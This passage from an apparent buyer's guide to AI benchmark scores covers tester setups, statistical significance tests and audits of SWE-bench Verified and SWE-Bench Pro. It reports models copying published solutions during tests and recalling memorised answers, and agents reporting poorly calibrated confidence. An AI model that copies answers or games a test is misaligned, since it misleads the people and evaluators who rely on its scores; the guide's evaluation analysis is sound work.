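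CAISI's setup may lower some models' scores more than others'. The table below compares CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified with higher scores from other sources. The higher scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 are the vendors' own, as listed by Morph, and those for the other two models come from the testing firm Vals AI.

| Model | Other figure | CAISI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 73.6% | 7.0 |
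| GLM-5.2 | 82.8% | 75.3% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% | about 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 81.0% | 1.6 |

The two Chinese models lose about 7 points and the two American ones about 2. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers' and suggests that its instructions, harness and token budget are the reason. It used the same harness and budget for every model, but a tight budget hurts a model that needs more steps. The test conditions may therefore explain part of the Chinese models' measured lag in coding. Four models are too few to be sure, and a buyer whose own software is as plain as CAISI's harness would face the same conditions anyway.

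### The limits of outside testers

Some outside testers have financial ties to the companies they test. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 now leads Scale's public leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but they are worth knowing about. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on an evaluator's board.

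CAISI has no model to sell, but it is part of the US government, which sees China as a rival in AI, and it can stop publishing results. Ro Khanna (2026), a US congressman, complained in an August letter that some of its results on Chinese models no longer appear.

Testers also depend on vendors for access. In February 2026, a SWE-bench ranking that gives every model the same instructions did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, then OpenAI's best coding model. Willison guessed that OpenAI hadn't yet made it available to developers. In July, two government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but the way it was hosted restricted which tests they could run, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's overall score for hacking ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

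Sometimes testers get more access than customers do. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. A security firm that buys the public versions may run into refusals that CAISI didn't.

Testing every model with the same generic settings can understate what some of them can do. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The effort setting can matter even more. SWE-rebench reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved nearly twice as many tasks at high effort as in its standard configuration.

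Settings may also explain why Scale's SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5 rose from 23.3% at launch to 41.8% on its current leaderboard, which lists the model at high effort. According to the leaderboard's footnotes, some models had 50 turns per task and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. Scale hasn't explained the rise, but higher effort and more turns probably caused it. A buyer who trusted the first score because it came from an outside source would have badly underestimated the model.

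Outside testers make technical mistakes too. Hosting errors can affect any tester, and a bug report from July 2026 describes a 60-second limit in one part of Scale's public grading code. If a project's software tests took longer than that, the code could count the task as a failure without showing an error.

The last problem is that outside figures arrive late, so the vendor's figure may be the only one available in the first weeks after a launch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI (2026) published its assessment of the model on July 17. Other delays are longer. In November, Morph found no entry on Scale's SWE-bench Pro leaderboard for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. OpenAI had already removed the leaderboard's second-place model, GPT-5.4, from Codex.

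### What to do when two figures conflict

DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI reported 73.6%. A buyer who finds two different scores like these should compare the benchmark version, the subset of tasks, the reasoning effort, the harness and the grader. It also helps to estimate how much each could affect the score.

| Condition | What is known | Could it explain the 7 points? |
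|---|---|---|
| Version | SWE-bench Verified in both cases | No |
| Subset | CAISI used 489 of the 500 tasks | Very little of it |
| Effort | Maximum in both cases | No |
| Harness | CAISI used a plain harness with a limited token budget | Probably most of it |
| Grader | CAISI describes its score as the share of software tests passed | No |

The 11 missing tasks could add at most 0.6 points to V4's score. Its 73.6% on 489 tasks is about 360 passes, and passing all 11 would bring it to 371 out of 500, or 74.2%. The grader can't explain the gap either, because giving credit for each software test passed could only raise CAISI's score compared with requiring every test to pass. That leaves the harness and its budget, which CAISI suspects are the cause.

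The buyer can then choose the figure whose test conditions are closer to the intended use. A firm that will run V4 in simple software with a strict spending limit should expect a result nearer 73.6%. A firm that will spend freely and tune its harness to the model has more reason to use 80.6%. If nothing explains a gap, the buyer should keep both figures and check whether they lead to different decisions.

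A comparison of V4 with Opus 4.6 should use scores from the same tester where possible. V4 is 5 points behind on CAISI's figures and 0.2 points behind on the vendors' own. For this kind of coding, the choice therefore depends on whether V4's lower price makes up for a deficit of up to 5 points.

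## Checking whether a difference is larger than chance

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness, and DeepSeek scored about 5 points lower. A buyer who accepts the test conditions still needs to check whether chance alone could produce a gap that large.

### Two kinds of luck

One source of chance is the choice of tasks. A benchmark contains a few hundred of the many possible tasks, and a different selection might have favored a different model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model always gave the same answer to the same question, its total would typically shift by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is very little evidence that one model is better.

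The other source of chance variation is the model, which rarely works through a task the same way twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three downloadable models in two harnesses at two temperature settings. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 points for the least variable combination and 6.0 for the most variable. In one harness, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same settings.

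Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The scores varied about as much as before even at temperature zero, where every run should in theory be identical. This happened because tiny differences in how the computers do the arithmetic can still change a word. In one pair of attempts at that setting, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose a different phrase. One attempt then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

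The 6-point figure is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs, so a buyer will usually see a smaller difference between runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which means two runs of the same system will differ by 3 points or more about one time in six. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each system to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

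The models in this study averaged between 16% and 64%. A model that passes nearly every task has fewer tasks that it might pass on one run and fail on another, so the newest models' scores probably vary less on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5's scores varied little in Liu and Han's reruns.

### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error when each task simply passes or fails:

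standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p) / n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

With one attempt per task, this formula already covers both the luck of the task selection and the variation between runs, so there is no need to add the latter separately. Averaging several runs reduces the variation between runs but not the luck of the task selection.

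These error bars suit a buyer who cares about similar tasks in general, as nearly every buyer does. NIST's February 2026 report on statistics notes that they are too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions alone. Many launch tables still have no confidence intervals or standard errors. CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 31, 2026, recommends that testers report one or the other, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

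Now take the firm choosing between models that scored 83% and 80%, and suppose that the test had 500 tasks. The standard errors are 1.7 and 1.8 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.7² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points

The lead divided by its standard error, known as z, is 3 / 2.5, or about 1.2. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time, so the 3-point lead could easily be chance. By convention, a lead is statistically significant when z reaches 1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time with equally good models. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 has a z of about 2.0, almost exactly at that threshold.

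### Comparing the models task by task

That calculation wastes information, because both models did the same 500 tasks. Many were easy for both or too hard for both, and those tasks give no clue about which model is better. A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which the models disagree:

z = (tasks only A passed − tasks only B passed) / √(tasks on which they disagree)

The same scores of 83% and 80% can come from very different sets of results.

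| | Frequent disagreement | Rare disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 370 | 390 |
| Only A passes | 45 | 25 |
| Only B passes | 30 | 10 |
| Neither passes | 55 | 75 |
| z | 15 / √75 ≈ 1.7 | 15 / √35 ≈ 2.5 |

Model A leads by 15 tasks in both columns. In the left column, the models' results differ on 75 tasks, and a 45–30 split is not very unusual in 75 coin tosses. A 25–10 split in 35 tosses is much rarer, so the lead in the right column is probably real.

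Pairing requires no extra testing if the tester has kept the results for each task, and it works well with repeated runs. Wang calculates the effect of both on HumanEval, an older test of 164 short programming problems. For a model that solves half of them, a lead has to be about 11 points to be significant if the tester compares only the totals. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

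### When only the totals are public

Vendors rarely publish results for each task, so a buyer usually can't do the paired test. The independent calculation is a cautious substitute. It ignores that models tend to fail the same tasks, so it usually makes a lead look less certain than it is. If z is still above 2, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

Wang offers a less strict rule, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For 83% against 80%, the difference is then about 1.7 standard errors (3 / 1.8), close to the result when the models often disagree. The rule comes from tests that mark answers right or wrong and may not hold for other kinds of test.

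If a lead passes under Wang's rule but not under the independent calculation, the task results are worth looking for, and some benchmarks publish them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found task-by-task files for 135 systems in the public SWE-bench records in November.

GPT-6 Astra's ten-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench (41.4% to 31.4%) is clearly larger than chance. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, the lead would be significant on any test with more than about 175 tasks, and Artificial Analysis' edition has 657. The doubts about the lead come from the harness and the settings, and adding tasks would not remove them.

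### The smallest lead worth noticing

This table gives the lead at which z reaches 1.96. It assumes that both models score around 80% and try each task once, and that the tasks are unrelated to one another. The last column also assumes that the models disagree on 15% of the tasks, as in the first case above. All figures except the number of tasks are in points.

| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Smallest lead, totals only | Smallest lead, paired results |
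|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 16 | 12 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The totals-only figures are about a quarter larger at scores near 50% and about a quarter smaller at 90%. A real lead of exactly the size in the table would go undetected about half the time. To have a four-in-five chance of being detected, a lead has to be about 40% larger, which is nearly 5 points with paired results on 500 tasks. Liu and Han arrive at about the same figure for their 445 coding tasks.

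The 12 in the top row comes from a different calculation, because the simple formulas are unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars of this kind are usually far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, explain the minimum for a paired test. Suppose models A and B get different results on six tasks, and A wins all six. If the models were equally good, the probability of one of them winning all six would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. With five tasks it would be about 6%, which is above the 5% cutoff. A significant lead therefore has to be at least six tasks, which is 12 points on a test of 50.

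Some published comparisons can't meet that minimum. AssistantBench, a test of web research, has 33 tasks in Srinivasan and Menzies' data, so the smallest significant lead is 18.2 points. The best and worst of the 32 runs they compared are 15.2 points apart. The same problem may affect OpenAI's result on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8%. If the test has 41 problems, as the percentages suggest, and each model tried each problem once, the lead is four problems, which isn't significant.

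Related tasks are another reason to want a bigger lead. A model that understands one spreadsheet will probably do well on all ten questions about it, so those questions provide less information than ten questions about different spreadsheets. Qiu drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that makes many variants of each problem. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each set used 100 different originals, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten originals. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, but the effect there is far smaller because tasks from the same project have much less in common than variants of the same mathematics problem.

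A buyer who compares every pair of models on a leaderboard will also find some leads that are statistically significant only by chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. These calculations also don't account for a vendor that publishes only its best run.

Smaller leads can still be real if the scoring is precise. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 accounting tasks, and 34 of the 36 gaps between them are significant even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Claude Fable 5's 3.8-point lead over Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is narrowly significant, although by the table above, a test that size would need a lead of about 6 points. The benchmark gives credit for each criterion an answer meets and apparently averages the scores over three attempts, which removes much of the luck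 in a single pass or fail. Even a very large test may not separate models that are nearly equal. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten.

### Why more tasks don't always help

A larger test gives a more precise score for a model in one harness, but it can't show whether the ranking would be the same in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) uses nearly 30,000 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents. It estimates how well model rankings from two different harnesses would agree, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

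The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks and Online-Mind2Web has 300, so the number of tasks alone doesn't determine how well rankings agree.

A simplified version of their formula for the reliability of a model ranking shows why:

reliability = M / (M + H/h + T/n)

The reliability of a test with h harnesses and n tasks is M / (M + H/h + T/n), where M is how much the models really differ, H is how much a model's standing depends on the harness, and T is how much it depends on the task. Adding tasks shrinks only T/n. For example, with invented values of M = 1, H = 1 and T = 10, two harnesses and 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.59. Infinitely many tasks would raise it to 0.67, while two more harnesses would raise it to 0.69 with the same 50 tasks.

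On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. By contrast, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raises the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. A buyer who wants a model for varied work should therefore prefer a modest lead on several benchmarks to a large lead on one.

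The estimates for single benchmarks are rough because each had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from almost 0 to 0.58. The problem also mostly disappears for a firm that buys a finished product, because rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99.

Even with a value of 0.99, neighbouring systems in the ranking may be too close to tell apart, because the value describes the whole list, from very weak systems to very strong ones. Srinivasan and Menzies used data from the same leaderboard and couldn't tell apart 40% of the pairs of systems on its 48 shared SWE-bench tasks.

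### A real lead may still be too small to matter

Statistical significance only shows that a lead probably isn't zero. To decide whether the lead is worth paying for, a buyer also needs the confidence interval and the cost of a failure. In the case where the models rarely disagree, the interval for A's 3-point lead runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If a firm processes 2,000 invoices a month, each failure costs $5 to fix, and the lead carries over to its invoices, Model A would prevent 14 to 106 failures a month, saving $70 to $530.

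If A costs $50 a month more than B, it is worth buying even if its advantage is at the low end of the range. If it costs $1,000 more, the firm should buy B, although A is almost certainly the better model. At $300 more, the benchmark isn't precise enough to show which one to buy.

The opposite mistake is to treat two models as equal because their difference isn't statistically significant. On the 48 SWE-bench tasks, the top run cost $170.78, and a run costing $34.16 scored 14.6 points lower. Srinivasan and Menzies couldn't rule out that chance explained the gap, but a real gap that large would matter a great deal to most firms. They could confirm that two runs were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of the pairs. The cheaper system is worth testing, in a trial that should be large enough to detect a gap the firm would care about.

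The standard error also leaves out differences in test conditions, so Anthropic's caution about leads below 3 points on coding tests applies even when the error bars are narrow.

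## Checking whether the test itself is sound

A model can lead by far more than chance would explain on a benchmark that marks correct work as wrong or lets models copy the answers. Such faults are best documented in coding benchmarks, because engineers have reviewed two of them task by task. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation five months later.

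Both benchmarks get their tasks in much the same way. Their makers take a change that programmers made to a real software project, roll the project back to its earlier state and ask the model to make the change. The grader then runs the software tests that came with the programmers' solution, and older tests that check whether anything else has broken. The model sees none of these tests. This method produces hundreds of realistic tasks with little effort, but the programmers wrote their tests to check one solution, and other correct solutions can fail them.

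### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench had many unclear or impossible tasks, so OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new set. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks rather than just hard ones.

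By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

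That figure is a share of only the tasks OpenAI audited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may be easy only because their graders accept incomplete work.

In about 49 of the 82 tasks, the software tests required details that weren't in the instructions. One set of tests used a new function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name would fail. In about 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the instructions described. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three problems with a mathematical function, but the instructions described only one of them.

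If the 82 tasks were impossible to pass from the instructions alone, a model could score at most 83.6% without guessing or remembering the missing details. That is less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

### What models remember

There is good evidence that some models relied on memory to solve test tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the software tests required a new option that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that option from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without relying on memory.

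OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced the original solution, or exact details of the instructions, for at least some tasks. In the published examples, Gemini needed only the task's ID, while GPT-5.2 and Claude also got a hint about the subject. This is convincing evidence of contamination in models from three vendors. But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, or how many points that added to its score.

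Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, looked for the effect by pairing benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes that came from the same projects but weren't in the benchmark. They gave two models only the project's name and a description of the problem, and asked which files needed changing. GPT-4.1 was right for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right for 64% and 57%.

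Contamination would produce gaps in this direction, but with 100 pairs both gaps could be due to chance. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's ten-point gap runs from −3 to +23 points. The other bug fixes were also public, so the models may have remembered some of them, which would make the gaps smaller. SWE-bench Verified is certainly contaminated, but the extent isn't known, so a buyer can't correct for it by taking a few points off every score.

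### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and less prone to contamination. It took the public tasks from projects with strict open-source licences, hoping to keep them out of training data, and made a separate set from companies' private code. Top models scored about 23% on the public set at launch, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI questioned the models and found fewer and milder signs that they remembered tasks from Pro than from Verified, and no model reproduced a complete Pro solution.

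The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one and a researcher made the final decisions, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

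This time the filter covered the whole benchmark, so the 30% is comparable with the 16.4% of all Verified tasks found to be faulty, not with the 59.4% of those OpenAI checked. The replacement had nearly twice the share of known faulty tasks, but Verified's true share may be higher because OpenAI checked only part of it.

The faults could raise or lower scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space but whose hidden software test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. But the engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was weak software tests that could pass an incomplete solution. The AI agents put that figure at 4.1%.

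The audit also shows that the best score on Pro, 80.3%, includes passes on broken tasks. Sound tasks make up only 65.9% to 72.6% of the benchmark, depending on which review is right, so even if the top model passed all of them, at least 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from broken tasks. The model could have passed those by guessing what the software tests checked for, by remembering or copying the solution, or because the tests were too weak, and the score doesn't show which.

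Datacurve, a startup, had measured the grading errors more directly in May. According to VentureBeat, it ran ten model setups three times each on 30 random tasks from Pro, then used an AI judge to check whether each solution worked. Pro's grader accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. VentureBeat adds these for a total error rate of about a third. If both figures are shares of all attempts, as that sum implies, the errors lowered the average score by about 15 points.

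Datacurve was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and Datacurve's AI judge can make mistakes too. But the later audits also found many software tests that rejected correct work, so Datacurve was probably right about the main problem.

### Answers obtained without solving the task

A model can also pass a task by finding the published solution during the test, without having seen it in training. While repairing Pro for a second edition, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked access to those solutions, only 237 of the 351 passes held up. The loss is

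(351 − 237) / 731 = 114 / 731 ≈ 15.6 points

so a score of 80% would fall to about 64%.

The model still passed about two-thirds of those tasks without the published solutions. A model that copies may therefore still be able to do the work, but its score is no guide to whether it can.

Some of the 114 passes may have changed to failures by chance, but chance should also turn some failures into passes. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of Pro in which blocking access to solutions turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance probably explains little of a drop that large.

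Some models copied far more than others, which is the bigger problem for a buyer comparing vendors. Datacurve found copied answers in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed from each of two Claude models, in about 1% of those from Gemini models, and in none from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Copied answers made up about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in that sample. A ranking that included those passes would have favoured Claude over GPT for reasons unrelated to coding skill.

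CAIS, which blocked access to published fixes in its own tests of Pro, warns that more capable models may find ways around such measures.

### Which way each fault moves a score

| Fault | Effect on the score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high | Three vendors' models recalled solutions or task details from Verified; size unknown |
| Grader rejects correct work | Too low | About 75 of the 500 tasks in Verified |
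| Grader accepts incomplete work | Too high | 4.1% to 9.4% of the tasks in Pro |
| Model copies the answer during the test | Too high | About 16 points for one model on Pro |

These faults can cancel out, so a believable score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. They can also make each other worse, because strict grading can favour the most contaminated model. If a grader requires a function name that the instructions don't state, most models are likely to fail, but a model that has memorised the original solution can supply the name. OpenAI found evidence that models with prior exposure to a task were more likely to pass when its instructions were incomplete.

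### The repaired edition

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. Automated audits flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding which were real. That is about two hours for each of the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits, a small effort for a benchmark that so many companies rely on.

If a task's instructions left something out, Dan and colleagues had an engineer add it, and didn't let the engineers rewrite a software test to match the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then solved the task from the revised instructions alone. Those instructions went into V2, the new edition, only if that solution passed. If the software tests themselves were at fault, the engineers usually removed the task. They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, and V2 has 642.

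| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement not stated | 119 | 22 | The instructions lead to the name "Sample.app", but the software test expects "Sample" |
| Instructions contradict the software tests | 10 | 5 | The instructions say a function takes one type of object, and the test gives it another |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The text names the exact block of code to change |
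| Software tests too weak | 1 | 33 | A new storage feature passes even if it never stores anything |
| Faulty grader or test computer | 228 | 19 | A program is missing, so the grader skips a check and counts it as a failure |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Rewording that fixed no fault |

The 480 tasks repaired or removed in V2 are 66% of the original 731. That is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's estimate was far too low. OpenAI counted only broken tasks, while V2's count also includes 223 tasks where the only specific change was to the grading files, often just to stop the grader running unrelated software tests.

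Some of the repairs clearly affected the results. The engineers corrected the instructions for 27 tasks. Every model setup had failed 18 of them on the old version, and all the leading systems now pass 15.

| Model | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard subset (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
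| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The models' scores differ much more on the hard subset, partly because of how Dan and colleagues chose its tasks. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed it, so a family that did badly during selection was likely to do badly on the subset too. Astra and Gemini are about level on the other 591 tasks, but Astra passes 46 of the hard ones and Gemini 30. This gap is a good reason to try Gemini on difficult work before buying it, but a poor estimate of how far behind Astra it would be on a firm's own tasks.

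V2 also doesn't remove contamination. It blocks models from finding solutions during the test, but those solutions were public before the models came out. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have memorised them, so some of the 99.4% could come from memory.

### A nearly saturated benchmark can still be useful

V2 is already saturated for the best models, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are about two tasks apart.

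Dan and colleagues argue that V2 is still worth running. Many firms use cheaper models, and the benchmark still shows differences between them. Haiku 5.5 fails about 82 tasks and Opus 5 fails four, which helps a firm judge whether the cheaper model is good enough. Comparisons of cost and speed are also fairer when every task is solvable and graded correctly. A company can also rerun the benchmark after each update to its own product and investigate any task that the product used to pass but now fails.

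Scale AI has an interest in keeping its benchmark in use, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, reach a similar conclusion about CORE-Bench Hard, a 45-task test of reproducing scientific results. Their group includes that benchmark's lead creator, so they aren't neutral either. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Most of these would have been hard to find earlier because weaker agents failed before they got far enough for a flaw such as a wrong answer key to matter.

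After the corrections, the leading agents still scored close to 100%. Several also did so on 19 tasks mostly from engineering and physics, fields the original didn't cover. That makes it more likely that they had a real skill and hadn't just adapted to the benchmark.

After each task on the corrected benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues also asked five agents how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A firm that hopes an agent will flag its own doubtful work should care more about this than about another percentage point of accuracy.

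A saturated benchmark is much less useful for choosing between the leading models. On V2, Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and Astra 96.9%. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports that on 100 harder tasks in a new benchmark, Fable scored 46.5% and Astra 63.7%. Pigott selected the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the low scores are partly by design. Still, a buyer who chose Fable for its small lead on V2 could easily be getting the weaker model for hard projects.

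### What OpenAI gained and lost

OpenAI deserves credit for exposing many of these faults. In its February audit, it criticised a benchmark it had helped create and published evidence that its own model had memorised solutions. In July it had to withdraw advice it had given five months earlier.

OpenAI also had something to gain from its retraction, because its own model had done badly on Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the firm's coding index. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in June because some models had copied solutions. GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 on the index, passing Claude Opus 4.8 at 73 and coming within a point of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's retraction a few weeks later further discredited Pro.

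The findings are still believable, because Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI did, and Scale AI, which had an incentive to defend its own benchmark, later repaired or removed most of the tasks. As Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI's audits have a different weakness. OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score using only the sound tasks. Scale AI did publish V2's tasks and the result for each one.

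### Signs a buyer can check

The best sign that a benchmark is sound is a public record of an audit. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would cover how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed and what they did about leaked answers. A buyer can also check whether the makers tested their grader on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the grader had to give full marks to a reference solution and zero to an unchanged project. For nearly half of the tasks, it also had to correctly grade a set of alternative, lazy and deliberately misleading solutions.

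A long list of corrections to a benchmark shouldn't put a buyer off, because a benchmark with no known faults may not have had a careful audit. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Buyers can also check the footnotes in launch posts for problems with a test. Ganhotra found notes about memorised tasks under the coding scores for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

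Private tasks are a good defence against contamination and copying. Pigott keeps 76 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks private. DeepSWE's tasks are public, but according to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote them from scratch and never added the solutions to the original projects, which limits contamination. Neither approach fixes a bad grader, and outsiders have more trouble spotting a bad grader when the tasks are private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturate about as much as public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle the question.

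A benchmark's age is a weaker sign of whether it is still reliable. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Pro became unreliable in less than a year. Checking whether outside testers still use a benchmark is more useful. The current coding index from Artificial Analysis includes neither Pro nor its replacement, DeepSWE.

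The last sign is that the top models have similar scores. Akhtar and colleagues rate 29 of their 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, but their method is strict because it treats a benchmark of 500 tasks as if it had only about 22 (the square root of 500). If the top five models scored between 73% and 80% on that benchmark, it would count as highly saturated, even though a 7-point lead on 500 tasks is clearly statistically significant by the usual formula. A simpler check is to compare the gap between first and fifth place with the smallest lead that would be significant on a benchmark of that size. If the gap is smaller, the benchmark can't rank the top five.

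Models whose scores cluster just below 100% may have mastered the tasks. But if scores stall well below that, as they did near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the tasks that every model fails may be broken, so a buyer should look for an audit of the benchmark before attributing the failures to the models.

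## Asking whether a pass would be accepted as professional work

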